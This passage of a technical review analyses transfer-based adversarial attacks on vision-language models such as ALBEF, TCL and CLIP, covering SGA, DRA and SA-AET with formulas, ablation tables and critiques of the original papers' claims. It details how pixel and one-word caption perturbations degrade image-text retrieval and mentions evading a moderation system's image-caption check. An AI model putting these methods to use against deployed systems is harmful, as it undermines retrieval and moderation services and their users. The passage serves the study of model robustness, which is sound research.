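This order of attacking the text, then the image, then the text again has become standard. *On Success and Simplicity* traces it to SGA and also finds it in several later attacks, including the Diverse Region Attack and its extension SA-AET. These later attacks mostly add terms to the objectives at each stage.

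### What the image stage computes

The two sums in the image formula are easier to understand after multiplying them out. They give one cosine similarity for every combination of caption and copy, 25 with five of each, and PGD lowers the total. Write $T$ for the sum of the caption directions and $u_s$ for the direction of the copy at scale $s$:

$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{f_T(t_i')}{\|f_T(t_i')\|},\qquad u_s=\frac{f_I(g(v',s))}{\|f_I(g(v',s))\|},\qquad J(v')=-\,T\cdot\sum_{s\in S}u_s$$

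The captions influence the image only through $T$, a single vector that stays the same throughout the image stage. Pushing an image away from five captions therefore amounts to pushing it away from their average direction. Using five captions also adds almost no computation, because the attacker encodes and sums them once, and each PGD step then takes as much computation as it would with one caption.

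The scale set takes more computation than the caption set because each copy of the image needs a forward and a backward pass through the image encoder. Ten PGD steps with five copies need 50 forward-backward passes instead of ten.

Unlike Sep-Attack's image objective, $J$ generally has a useful gradient from the first step, because it measures how well the image matches the captions rather than its distance from the clean image.

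All three formulas need only the separate encoders, which all four tested models have. They don't use the joint embedding of a fused model, which Co-Attack targets on ALBEF. On fused models, the altered embeddings can still cause errors by pushing correct answers off the shortlist.

### Resizing the clean image or the altered one

Lu and colleagues give the image stage both as the formula above and as pseudocode, and the two disagree about what to resize. The formula resizes $v'$, the image the attacker is currently altering, so the copies change with every step. The pseudocode makes the copies from the clean image $v$ before the PGD loop starts and never updates them:

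$$v_i=\mathrm{resize}(v,s_i)+0.05\cdot\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Inside the loop it then maximizes the same expression over $v'$ using these stored copies.

Taken literally, the pseudocode cannot produce an attack. The expression in the loop no longer contains $v'$, so its gradient with respect to $v'$ is zero everywhere, and PGD leaves the image at its starting point.

One could read it more charitably, as an instruction to compute the gradient at the stored copies and apply it to $v'$. But the copies never change, so the gradient wouldn't either. Every pixel would move 0.5/255 in the same direction at each step and reach the 2/255 limit after four steps, which is equivalent to a one-step attack with a step size of 2/255. The other six steps would do nothing.

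The formula is the reading that makes sense, because it lets the attacker compute how each pixel affects the similarity through the resizing and the encoder, and recompute this whenever the image changes. Gradients can pass through bicubic resizing because each pixel of a resized copy is a fixed weighted sum of pixels in $v'$, and the same weights carry the gradient back.

It is unclear where the noise is added. The formula omits it, and the pseudocode draws it once. Drawing new noise at each step would be more demanding, since a perturbation can adapt to a noise pattern that stays the same for ten steps. The conference supplement repeats the pseudocode unchanged, and the example commands in the code repository only pass a list of scales to the program, so neither clarifies how the noise is used. The list contains 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 but not 1, so the program presumably adds the full-size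 image automatically.

### A worked example

A made-up example with three-dimensional embeddings shows the effect of using the average direction. Two captions of the same image have the embeddings $t_1=(1,0,0)$ and $t_2=(0.6,0.8,0)$, and the image has the embedding $v=(0.8,0.4,0.447)$. All three have length 1, so the cosine similarity between the image and a caption is their dot product, which is 0.8 for both captions.

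Suppose the pixel budget lets the attacker turn the image's embedding by 45 degrees, and the attacker uses only $t_1$. The angle between $v$ and $t_1$ grows from 36.9 to 81.9 degrees, so their similarity falls to 0.14. The embedding is now about $(0.14,0.66,0.74)$. Its similarity to $t_2$ is still 0.61, because much of the turn was in the direction in which $t_2$ differs from $t_1$.

With both captions, the attacker turns the image away from $T=t_1+t_2=(1.6,0.8,0)$ instead. The angle to $T$ grows from 26.6 to 71.6 degrees. The embedding ends at about $(0.28,0.14,0.95)$, and its similarity to each caption is 0.28.

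To see who wins, the example needs a wrong caption. One with the embedding $(-0.73,0.08,0.68)$ has nothing to do with the clean image but scores 0.45 against both altered ones:

| Image | Similarity to $t_1$ | Similarity to $t_2$ | Similarity to the wrong caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.25 |
| Turned 45° away from $t_1$ | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Turned 45° away from $t_1+t_2$ | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

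The attack on $t_1$ alone fails because text retrieval still ranks a correct caption first. The attack on the sum leaves $t_1$ closer to the image than the first attack does, but it succeeds because it uses less of the turn on a caption that was already outranked.

The example exaggerates the benefit because its two captions have a similarity of only 0.6. If their similarity were 0.9 and everything else stayed the same, turning away from $t_1$ alone would lower the second caption's score to 0.26, and the wrong caption would only have to score higher than that. The caption set therefore helps most when people describe an image in very different ways. "A man on a bike" and "a cyclist rides down the street" probably give an attacker much the same direction.

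A plain sum also has the weakness that it weights every caption equally. Suppose an image has five captions, four at $t_1$ and one at $t_2$. The sum points almost the same way as $t_1$, and turning the image embedding 45 degrees away from it leaves a similarity of 0.15 to $t_1$ and 0.51 to $t_2$. The caption at $t_2$ still ranks above a wrong caption at 0.45, so the attack fails despite using all five captions. An attacker could instead give more weight to whichever caption is currently closest to the image. Lu and colleagues don't test this, although it follows from their argument that one caption that still matches the image can make the attack fail.

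Attacks on real surrogate models succeed more easily than the one in the example. On ALBEF, attacking one caption usually pushes all five captions well out of the top ten. The example is closer to what might happen on a target model, where the same pixel changes turn the embedding less and a caption left out of the attack can rank first.

### What captions and scales each contribute

Lu and colleagues varied the size of one set while keeping the other at its usual size. They generated the adversarial examples on ALBEF from Flickr30K, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel and one word per caption. They list the target as CLIP-ViT in the main text but as TCL in the detailed results. The target must be TCL, because the standard setting reaches 45.94% at text retrieval R@1, which is close to the attack's 45.42% on TCL in the main experiments and far from its 33.38% on CLIP-ViT.

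These are the attack success rates on TCL in percent:

| Captions | Scales | R@1 (TR) | R@5 (TR) | R@10 (TR) | R@1 (IR) | R@5 (IR) | R@10 (IR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 40.04 | 18.99 | 12.53 | 51.14 | 30.93 | 23.17 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 45.52 | 22.51 | 15.13 | 54.69 | 33.45 | 25.28 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 45.84 | 23.82 | 15.43 | 54.67 | 34.69 | 26.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 46.05 | 25.03 | 16.23 | 55.16 | 35.66 | 27.13 |
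| 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 45.94 | 24.82 | 16.13 | 55.21 | 35.99 | 27.15 |
| 5 | 1 only | 34.04 | 13.17 | 8.62 | 44.12 | 25.95 | 19.25 |
| 5 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 44.57 | 22.70 | 14.63 | 54.55 | 34.36 | 26.22 |
| 5 | 0.25 to 1.75 | 44.15 | 24.22 | 16.13 | 55.10 | 35.35 | 26.81 |

The scales matter about twice as much as the captions. Using only the original image size loses 11.90 points at R@1 in text retrieval, while using only one caption loses 5.90. In image retrieval, the losses are 11.09 and 4.07 points. The ratio is also close to two at R@5 and R@10 in both retrieval directions.

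This fits badly with Lu and colleagues' explanation of their results. They argue that transfer between VLP models depends on modelling how images and captions relate, and that techniques from image classification help little. Yet the scale set is such a technique, since it resizes images without using captions. It improves the attack about twice as much as the other addition, the caption set, which gives the relation between images and captions a larger role.

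In text retrieval, the second caption adds 5.48 of the 5.90 points gained at R@1. The main result for this transfer has a spread of 0.60 points, presumably over repeated runs, so the small R@1 differences between using two to five captions could be chance. Later captions add more at R@5, where the second caption adds only 3.52 of the 5.83 points. To succeed at R@5, the attack has to push every correct caption out of the top five rather than just out of first place, so a caption it has hardly moved is a bigger obstacle.

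Using more captions also helps the attack in image retrieval, where each query is a single caption. Each altered image is the correct result for five queries, one for each of its captions, so an image moved away from only one caption may still rank first for the others.

The scales show a similar pattern. Adding copies at 0.75 and 1.25 times the original size accounts for 10.53 of the 11.90 points gained in text retrieval. Adding copies at 0.5 and 1.5 gains only another 1.37 points in text retrieval and 0.66 in image retrieval, while raising the number of encoder passes from 30 to 50. Adding 0.25 and 1.75 lowers the text-retrieval rate by 1.79 points, possibly because an image at a quarter of its original size has lost too much detail to give a useful gradient. Lu and colleagues describe a positive correlation between the range of scales and transfer, but it holds only up to the range they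 chose.

Resizing may not account for all of the scale set's contribution. Each extra copy has its own noise, and averaging gradients over several noisy images can improve transfer by itself. It isn't clear whether the run at the original size included any noise, and no run used five noisy copies of the same size. Seven copies at the widest range of scales did worse than five, which suggests that the number of copies isn't the only factor.

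Robustness to resizing can't fully explain the gain either, because the scale set adds almost 12 points on TCL, which takes images of the same size as ALBEF and so receives the altered image without resizing. That robustness would clearly help on CLIP, where the experimenters shrink images from 384 to 224 pixels a side before testing.

The ablation doesn't include a run with both a single caption and a single scale, so it can't show how much the two contribute together. If their contributions added up, that run would reach about 28%. The true figure would be lower if captions and scales partly substitute for each other, and higher if each works better with the other present. At 28%, the attack would still beat Co-Attack's 15.21% by about 13 points, which would have to come from other differences, such as targeting the separate embeddings instead of the joint one, or choosing the words against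 the image.

All these numbers also come from one dataset and one pair of models, the most closely related pair tested. The balance between captions and scales may differ on CLIP.

### Changing the order, or adding a round

Lu and colleagues also tried two other sequences of stages, again transferring attacks from ALBEF to TCL on Flickr30K with the same limits. One starts and ends with the image. The other adds an image stage and a text stage at the end.

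| Stages | R@1 (TR) | R@5 (TR) | R@10 (TR) | R@1 (IR) | R@5 (IR) | R@10 (IR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, image, text | 45.42 | 24.93 | 16.48 | 55.25 | 36.01 | 27.25 |
| Image, text, image | 45.84 | 26.43 | 18.24 | 56.45 | 36.39 | 27.60 |
| Text, image, text, image, text | 48.37 | 26.63 | 19.44 | 57.19 | 38.08 | 28.72 |

Starting with the image gives slightly higher rates in all six columns, by 0.35 to 1.76 points. Lu and colleagues conclude that the order hardly matters, which seems right, though the comparison is slightly uneven. The image-first sequence contains two image stages, which are probably the slow part because each takes 50 forward and backward passes through the encoder. The small gain may come from this extra computation.

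Adding a round raises text retrieval R@1 by 2.95 points and image retrieval R@1 by 1.94, but Lu and colleagues estimate that it doubles the computation. Four extra captions add 5.90 points with almost no extra computation. The experiment doesn't show why the extra round helps. The second image stage uses newly chosen captions, but if it continues from the image that the first stage produced, it may also benefit just from more PGD steps. A run with 20 steps in a single image stage would have distinguished these two explanations.

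Lu and colleagues infer from these results that SGA benefits from cross-modal guidance rather than from a particular order. But all three sequences use cross-modal guidance, so comparing them can't show how much it contributes. The comparison also omits the shorter sequence of one text stage and one image stage, which would have shown whether the final text stage is worth keeping. *On Success and Simplicity* argues that attackers should drop that stage.

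## How far set-level attacks transfer in retrieval, and which modality does the work

SGA almost always fools the surrogate model used to craft the attack, with an R@1 success rate of at least 96.75% for all four surrogates on both Flickr30K and MSCOCO. Against other models, the rate ranges from 11% to 73%. Lu and colleagues report the following R@1 success rates for changes of at most 2/255 per pixel and one word per caption. Each cell gives text retrieval first and image retrieval second.

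Flickr30K:

| Surrogate | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | – | 45.42 / 55.25 | 33.38 / 44.16 | 34.93 / 46.57 |
| TCL | 48.91 / 60.34 | – | 33.87 / 44.88 | 37.74 / 48.30 |
| CLIP-ViT | 13.40 / 27.22 | 16.23 / 30.76 | – | 38.76 / 47.79 |
| CLIP-CNN | 11.42 / 24.80 | 14.91 / 28.82 | 31.24 / 42.12 | – |

MSCOCO:

| Surrogate | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
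| ALBEF | – | 58.56 / 65.38 | 57.06 / 65.25 | 58.95 / 66.52 |
| TCL | 65.93 / 73.30 | – | 56.34 / 63.99 | 59.44 / 65.70 |
| CLIP-ViT | 33.41 / 44.64 | 37.54 / 47.76 | – | 58.93 / 65.83 |
| CLIP-CNN | 31.61 / 43.00 | 34.81 / 45.95 | 56.62 / 60.77 | – |

The MSCOCO rates are higher throughout, probably because its test set is five times as large. With 25,000 captions to choose from instead of 5,000, a wrong caption more often scores almost as high as the right one, so a small perturbation is enough to reverse their order.

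*On Success and Simplicity* reruns SGA with the same limits and gets transfer rates that are all within 2.4 points of the original ones. It also adds BLIP as a target on Flickr30K. Examples made on ALBEF fool BLIP 36.07% of the time in text retrieval and 45.59% in image retrieval, while the rates for examples made on CLIP-CNN are 13.62% and 27.19%, respectively.

### Pixels or words

A joint success rate doesn't show whether the altered image or the altered caption caused the failure. Lu and colleagues also tested each half of the attack alone, and the answer depends on the target. These are R@1 rates for examples made on ALBEF from Flickr30K, again with text retrieval first:

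| What the attacker changes | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only, plain PGD | 3.06 / 6.79 | 8.96 / 13.21 | 10.34 / 14.65 |
| Pixels only, SGA | 21.18 / 28.00 | 10.92 / 16.72 | 12.52 / 17.77 |
| One word only, BERT-Attack | 12.64 / 28.07 | 29.33 / 43.17 | 32.69 / 46.11 |
| One word only, SGA | 12.64 / 26.43 | 27.24 / 36.82 | 27.97 / 37.77 |
| Both, Sep-Attack | 17.60 / 32.95 | 31.17 / 45.23 | 32.82 / 45.49 |
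| Both, SGA | 45.42 / 55.25 | 33.38 / 44.16 | 34.93 / 46.57 |

On CLIP-ViT, changing the text accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect, as it did in Co-Attack. The full SGA beats BERT-Attack, which replaces a single word, by only four points in text retrieval and one in image retrieval.

Sep-Attack, which doesn't coordinate its two halves, beats SGA in image retrieval on CLIP-ViT by 45.23% to 44.16%, although Lu and colleagues claim that SGA is superior in all black-box settings. The exception is small and disappears at R@10, where SGA leads by 20.84% to 19.95%. The rerun in *On Success and Simplicity* has the same order (45.23% to 44.07%), so the exception isn't an accident of one run. Co-Attack also beats SGA in that rerun, at 44.94%, whereas Lu and colleagues measured it at 36.48%.

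SGA's lead over a plain word swap is larger on MSCOCO in Lu and colleagues' results, but it shrinks in the rerun. From ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, they report 44.94% for BERT-Attack alone in text retrieval and 52.28% in image retrieval, about 12 and 13 points below SGA. In the rerun, BERT-Attack reaches 53.19% and 63.43% while SGA hardly changes, which reduces the lead to 4.9 and 2.0 points. The two papers report almost identical BERT-Attack results on Flickr30K, so something about the MSCOCO baseline must differ. Perhaps Lu and colleagues chose the replacement words against a different embedding. On Flickr30K, choosing them against ALBEF's full text embedding instead of its summary vector lowers BERT-Attack's results on CLIP-ViT by six or seven points.

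Guidance from sets of captions and scales improves the image most in transfers between ALBEF and TCL. From ALBEF to TCL, SGA's pixel changes alone fool the target model on 21.18% of text-retrieval queries, seven times the rate of plain PGD. From TCL to ALBEF, the rate rises from 6.15% with PGD to 27.11% with SGA's pixel changes. The guidance also helps from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN, where the rate doubles from 5.36% to 11.24%. In the other nine transfers, it adds between zero and 3.5 points in text retrieval.

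The text and image changes also combine differently on the two kinds of target. On TCL, the attack success rate is 12.64% when only the text is changed and 21.18% when only the image is changed, but 45.42% when both are, well above the sum. On CLIP-ViT, the joint rate is below the sum. A plausible reason is that TCL usually scores the right caption well above the others, so many queries fail only when both text and image are changed, while CLIP-ViT's margins are thinner, so the two changes often break the same queries.

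SGA's word substitutions transfer less well than BERT-Attack's. Lu and colleagues tested twelve transfers in two retrieval directions, and SGA's words did worse in 22 of the 24 cases, tied in one and did better in one. BERT-Attack ignores the image when it picks a word, so choosing words to suit the image seems to have made them less transferable. The rerun also supports this, since leaving out SGA's final text stage raised its success rates on CLIP-ViT from 32.39% and 44.07% to 35.71% and 48.32%.

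The attacker's choice of substitute word may not matter much. *On Success and Simplicity* tests two defences that assume the defender knows which word the attacker changed. Against SGA transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, replacing that word with a random string lowered the attack success rate on text retrieval only from 32.39% to 30.31%, and deleting it lowered the rate to 27.85%. SGA's image perturbation alone achieves about 11%, so most of the remaining success must come from the caption having lost an important word, which neither defence restores.

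*On Success and Simplicity* concludes that text attacks do more for transfer than image attacks. This holds for plain PGD and for CLIP targets, but not for SGA transfer between ALBEF and TCL. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, find the same pattern with their DeBias-Attack and a larger pixel budget of 8/255. When the surrogate is ALBEF, leaving out the image changes weakens the attack on ALBEF and TCL more than leaving out the word changes does. The gap is smaller on the CLIP models.

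### Why some directions work better than others

SGA succeeds on 33.38% of text-retrieval queries when transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, and on 13.40% in the reverse direction. Lu and colleagues describe this as better transfer from fused models to aligned ones, which makes ALBEF sound like a better surrogate than CLIP.

Most of the difference comes from the target model, and the model used to choose the words hardly matters. Words that BERT-Attack chooses on any of the four models, including CLIP-ViT itself, fool CLIP-ViT on 27% to 30% of text-retrieval queries, but they fool ALBEF on only 9% to 12%. CLIP-ViT is more sensitive to a changed word, and it was also the weaker retriever before the attack.

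The same caution applies to comparing transfer within and across families. In text retrieval, ALBEF's joint rate is 12 points higher on TCL, which shares its architecture, than on CLIP-ViT. This gap understates the advantage of a shared architecture for image perturbations, because the text perturbations work better on CLIP-ViT. With image perturbations alone, the rate on TCL is about twice that on CLIP-ViT.

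Even that probably understates the advantage, because some of the image attack's apparent success on CLIP may come from shrinking ALBEF's 384-pixel images to CLIP's 224. Images made with plain PGD on ALBEF fool CLIP-ViT on 8.96% of text-retrieval queries, compared with 1.10% for those made on CLIP-CNN, which belongs to the same family as CLIP-ViT and needs no resizing. It seems unlikely that ALBEF is eight times as good a surrogate for CLIP-ViT as another CLIP model.

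Attack strength also seems to make little difference to transfer. Lu and colleagues ran ten versions of Sep-Attack's and Co-Attack's image perturbations on ALBEF and TCL, aimed at different embeddings. Success rates ranged from 31% to 78% on the surrogate, but only from 7.1% to 9.0% on CLIP-ViT. Raising the pixel budget doesn't help much either. Yu and colleagues ran PGD at 8/255 and got 10.95% from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT and 4.80% from CLIP-ViT to TCL. Lu and colleagues got 4.85% from CLIP-ViT to TCL at only 2/255.

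All of this would make sense if resizing images to 384 pixels first made CLIP-ViT lose about 7% of its correct results, whether or not the images had been attacked. SGA's pixel changes would then account for only about four of the 10.92 points. Lu and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to resize unaltered images in the same way and count the failures.

Both CLIP models take 224-pixel images, so resizing doesn't affect the comparison between them. Transfer again depends on direction, with a success rate of 38.76% from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN and 31.24% the other way. With adversarial images alone, the gap is wider, at 11.24% against 3.19%. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference between directions to the greater robustness of vision transformers, which earlier work on image classification had found. Their direct attacks with plain PGD fit this explanation, succeeding 86.46%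 of the time on CLIP-CNN and 70.92% on CLIP-ViT. SGA's white-box rates, 99.24% and 99.08%, are too close to 100% to compare the models' robustness. On MSCOCO, the transfer gap in text retrieval is only 2.3 points.

Sharing a type of image encoder with the target model doesn't seem to help an attacker. ALBEF and TCL both use transformer image encoders, yet adversarial examples made on them do slightly better on CLIP-CNN than on CLIP-ViT. In text retrieval, the difference is 3.87 points for TCL and 1.55 for ALBEF. The ALBEF difference is hard to distinguish from noise because the CLIP-CNN figure alone varies by 0.99.

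### First place, the top ten and the pixel budget

The results so far measure how often an attack removes the correct answer from first place. Success rates are much lower when the attack must push every correct answer out of the top ten. From ALBEF to CLIP-ViT on Flickr30K, SGA's text-retrieval rate drops from 33.38% at R@1 to 13.50% at R@5 and 9.04% at R@10. About 272 images lose their correct top-ranked caption, but no more than 90 lose all their correct captions from the top ten. In image retrieval, the rate falls from 44.16% at R@1 to 20.84% at R@10. From CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, the text-retrieval rate falls from 13.40% to 1.35% over the same range, so the attack has almost no effect on users who look through ten results.

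The drop is much smaller on the surrogate, ALBEF, where SGA still succeeds on 92.30% of text-retrieval queries at R@10. SGA pushes the correct captions far down the list on ALBEF, but usually only a few places on another model. Those few places matter more in a larger collection such as MSCOCO, where the success rate from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT is still 31.55% at R@10.

The pixel budget matters just as much when comparing papers. The main experiments in *On Success and Simplicity* keep SGA's limit of 2/255. Yu and colleagues use 8/255, like *Transform to Transfer*. Both the 2026 papers with SGA reruns count success over originally correct matches, as Lu and colleagues apparently do, so their figures for the same attack ought to be comparable once the budget is the same. These are SGA's R@1 rates on Flickr30K with ALBEF as the surrogate:

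| Pixel budget | Source | TCL | CLIP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Lu and colleagues | 45.42 / 55.25 | 33.38 / 44.16 |
| 2/255 | *On Success and Simplicity* | 45.84 / 55.43 | 32.39 / 44.07 |
| 8/255 | Yu and colleagues | 87.42 / 88.56 | 37.05 / 47.01 |
| 8/255 | *On Success and Simplicity* | – | 42.94 / 55.19 |
| 16/255 | *On Success and Simplicity* | – | 46.99 / 57.86 |

Quadrupling the pixel budget to 8/255 nearly doubles SGA's attack success rate for text retrieval on TCL, to 87.42%, and raises it on CLIP-ViT by between 4 and 11 points. We would expect this pattern if image perturbations account for much of the attack's success within a model family and text perturbations account for most of it across families. A paper that tests at 8/255 can therefore report a rate near 90% from ALBEF to TCL without improving on SGA.

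The two runs at 8/255 also differ from each other, by 5.9 points in text retrieval and 8.2 in image retrieval. Yu and colleagues use 8 steps where the other runs use 10, which may explain part of the gap. If a new attack beats a published SGA figure by five points, the whole gain may come from its setup, so the only safe comparison is with the SGA run in the same paper. For example, DeBias-Attack's 70.06% in text retrieval from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT should be compared with the 37.05% for SGA in the same paper, not with 33.38%.

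Every paper keeps the limit of one word, although on CLIP the word limit matters more than the pixel limit. *On Success and Simplicity* varies both limits for its own simplified attack, SimVLA, transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT. A second word raises text-retrieval success from 52.52% to 69.33%. Doubling the pixel limit to 4/255 raises it only to 55.95%, and the pixel limit has to reach 16/255 to match the gain from a second word, with 72.15% success. On TCL, a second word still helps more than doubling the pixel limit, but by a smaller margin (80.40% against 74.18%).

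### Who could change both the image and the caption?

All the joint rates are for an attacker who can alter both the image and its caption. Yu and colleagues assume such an attacker in their threat model, but don't say how the attacker would gain control of both the query and the item it should retrieve.

In most retrieval systems the attacker wouldn't. In image retrieval, a person who wants their photograph to stay out of the results can change its pixels before uploading it, but the caption is somebody else's query. In text retrieval the attacker's photograph is the query, and the captions sit in a database that normally belongs to whoever runs the service. In both cases the relevant figures are those for pixels alone. For SGA on Flickr30K, with ALBEF as the surrogate and a limit of 2/255, they are:

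| Target | Photo in the collection (IR), R@1 | R@10 | Photo as the query (TR), R@1 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCL | 28.00 | 9.16 | 21.18 | 5.91 |
| CLIP-ViT | 16.72 | 4.34 | 10.92 | 1.52 |
| CLIP-CNN | 17.77 | 4.65 | 12.52 | 2.47 |

These are a third to a half of the joint rates at R@1, and a smaller fraction at R@10. The CLIP figures may also include failures caused by resizing alone. The test appears to alter every image before ranking them, so it presumably doesn't quite match the case of one person adding an altered photo to a collection of clean images. Nobody has reported whether the attack is easier or harder in that case.

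Lu and colleagues also consider an attacker who can change only the query, and say that SGA consistently beats existing methods there too. This holds for image queries but not for all caption queries. When attacks are transferred from TCL to ALBEF, SGA's word changes succeed on 24.77% of caption queries, compared with 27.13% for Co-Attack's. It is also hard to see why anyone would attack a caption query, since the person typing it would only make their own search results worse.

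An attacker more plausibly controls both the image and the text when one person supplies them together and a model judges them as a pair. Someone who writes a social media post, for example, chooses both the photograph and the caption, and a moderation system might check whether they match. This task is closer to visual entailment than to retrieval, because the attacker needs to change the verdict on one pair, not its rank among thousands. The one-word limit fits this case less well, because the poster can rewrite the whole caption unless human readers still have to get the original message. In that case, a substitute word that changes the meaning is useless.

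## Sampling images along the optimization path

SGA's five resized copies of an image differ in size and noise but carry the same perturbation, which came from the surrogate's gradients. Gao, Jia and colleagues (2024) argued in *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region* that the copies are therefore too alike. If the perturbation exploits a quirk of the surrogate, all five copies share that dependence, and averaging over them won't remove it.

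Gao and colleagues ran SGA on Flickr30K with ALBEF as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Resizing raised the attack success rate for text retrieval at R@1 from 70.07% to 87.88% on TCL and from 30.55% to 36.69% on CLIP-ViT, while the rate on ALBEF itself stayed at 99.9%. They attribute the remaining gap between surrogate and targets to overfitting. The gap alone can't establish that, because a model with different weights would probably be harder to attack even without overfitting.

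Their attack, which later papers call the Diverse Region Attack (DRA), computes gradients on blends of the current adversarial image, the previous one and the clean image. They include the clean image because it does not depend on the surrogate model.

### One step of DRA

Let $v$ be the clean image, $v^{(k)}$ the current adversarial image and $v^{(k-1)}$ the previous one. These three images are the corners of a triangle in pixel space. $J(x,t)$ measures how badly image $x$ matches caption $t$ on the surrogate, which the attacker tries to raise. The perturbation limit is 8/255 and the step size is 2/255. Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 100 in the clean image, 104 in the previous image and 106 in the current one.

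1. Blend the three images. The attacker draws five sets of random weights and forms five points in the triangle:

   $$e_j=a_j\,v+b_j\,v^{(k-1)}+c_j\,v^{(k)},\qquad a_j+b_j+c_j=1$$

   With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the pixel has a brightness of 105.

2. Compute a trial step from each blend:

   $$p_j=\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla J(e_j,t)\big)$$

3. Add each trial step to the current image and keep the blend whose step hurts the match with the caption most. Gao and colleagues call this text-guided selection:

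   $$m=\arg\max_j J\big(v^{(k)}+p_j,\,t\big)$$

4. Resize the winning blend to SGA's five scales, add noise, sum the gradients and move the current image:

   $$v^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{B[v,\epsilon]}\Big(v^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\sum_{s\in S}\nabla J\big(g(e_m,s),t\big)\Big)$$

   If the sum is positive at this pixel, its brightness rises from 106 to 108, the most the limit allows.

The attacker thus computes the gradient on one image and applies it to another. The attacker uses the trial steps only to choose the best blend, then discards them. SGA is the special case in which the current image always has a weight of 1.

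The triangle is long and thin for most of the attack. Consecutive adversarial images differ by at most 2/255 per pixel, while both can be 8/255 away from the clean image. Blending therefore mostly turns the perturbation down. With $\delta^{(k)}=v^{(k)}-v$ for the perturbation after step $k$, each blend is

$$e_j=v+b_j\,\delta^{(k-1)}+c_j\,\delta^{(k)}$$

No two points in the triangle differ by more than 8/255 at any pixel, while the noise in the last step has a standard deviation of about 13/255. The blending therefore adds little variety compared with what SGA already had. It may still matter, because a model can be far more sensitive to a perturbation built from its own gradients than to random noise of the same size.

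Text-guided selection also counteracts the sampling because it tends to favour blends close to the current image. The step that most raises $J$ for the current image is roughly the one computed at that image. When Gao and colleagues examined the selected blends, the current image's average share was typically above 60% and at most 85%. The previous image contributed 5% to 25%, and the clean image 5% to 15%. If the attacker drew points uniformly from the triangle and always chose the one closest to the current image, that image's average share would be 63%. Much higher shares suggest that the random weights favour the current image even before selection, but Gao and colleagues don't say how they draw the weights.

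### Choosing a word against three images

SGA's last stage picks the replacement word that fits the final adversarial image worst. DRA scores each candidate caption $\tau$ against all three corners of the last triangle, where $K$ is the number of steps:

$$t'=\arg\max_{\tau\in B[t,\epsilon_t]}\ \lambda J(v,\tau)+\mu J\big(v^{(K)},\tau\big)+\nu J\big(v^{(K-1)},\tau\big)$$

Gao and colleagues chose weights of 0.6 for the clean image and 0.2 for each adversarial image. In their tests, only the clean image's weight made much difference, and only on CLIP. With ALBEF as the surrogate, raising that weight from 0.2 to 0.6 increased the attack's text-retrieval success rate on CLIP-ViT from about 42% to 46%. Splitting the remaining 0.4 differently between the two adversarial images changed the rate by less than 0.4 points. On TCL, the success rate was between 89.67% and 91.57% for every combination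 they tried.

This fits the earlier finding that SGA's words transfer worse than words chosen without an adversarial image. DRA's rule gives the clean image most of the weight in choosing words. Gao and colleagues didn't test a weight of 1, which would amount to keeping the words from the first text stage.

### SA-AET moves the samples toward the clean image

In *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack*, Jia, Gao and colleagues (2024) extended DRA into SA-AET. They divided the triangle into six parts according to the order of the three weights and restricted sampling to one part at a time. With ALBEF as the surrogate, examples transferred best when the clean image had the largest weight and the current image the smallest, and worst when the previous image had the largest weight and the clean image the smallest.

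SA-AET therefore uses only blends with $a>b>c$. If the draws are uniform within that region, the average blend is 61% clean image, 28% previous image and 11% current image, nearly the reverse of what DRA selects. The example pixel's brightness would be about 101.8 instead of 105.

Sampling from the best region, which has a sixth of the triangle's area, gave more transfer than sampling from the whole triangle. The position of the samples therefore seems to matter more than their spread, although Jia and colleagues present the result as a refinement of diverse sampling.

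Their theoretical argument also concerns position. It uses a quantity called interaction, which measures how much the effect of changing one pixel depends on changes to another. Earlier work on image classifiers found that perturbations with less interaction tend to transfer better. Jia and colleagues approximate the average interaction after $t$ steps. For SGA they get

$$I_{\mathrm{SGA}}=Bt^3+(A-B)t^2$$

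where $A$ and $B$ depend on the slope and curvature of the loss at the clean image. Their formula for the triangle attack should reduce to this one when $b=0$ and $c=1$, but it doesn't, because the derivation combines terms from two different steps. Redoing the calculation from their update rules gives

$$I_{\mathrm{triangle}}=At^2+Bt(t-1)\big[(b+c)t-2b\big]$$

This reduces to SGA's formula, and from the second step on it is lower than SGA's whenever $B$ is positive and the clean image has some weight. The conclusion therefore holds despite the error, as far as the approximation holds. But $b$ and $c$ are fixed in this argument, so it involves no random sampling or variety. The interaction is lowest when both are zero, which means computing every gradient at the clean image. That would repeat a one-step attack ten times, which DRA and SA-AET both avoid. The theorem also leaves out the sign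 function, the pixel limit and the resizing.

### The caption subspace

SA-AET's other addition is to compare images and captions in a reduced embedding space. Jia and colleagues argue that many dimensions of an image embedding have nothing to do with text, and that these dimensions distort the similarity and tie the attack to the surrogate. They build the reduced space as follows:

1. Take a random 40% of the captions in the test set and encode them with the surrogate.
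2. Stack the embeddings in a matrix and apply singular value decomposition. This yields perpendicular directions $q_1,q_2,\dots$, ordered by how strongly the captions as a group point along them.
3. Form the projection matrix from $r$ of these directions:

   $$P=\sum_{i=1}^{r}q_iq_i^{\top}$$

4. Multiply every image and caption embedding by $P$ before taking their dot product.

The projection removes the part of an embedding outside the directions it keeps. For example, if the captions use only the first two of three dimensions, an image at $(0.6,0,0.8)$ becomes $(0.6,0,0)$.

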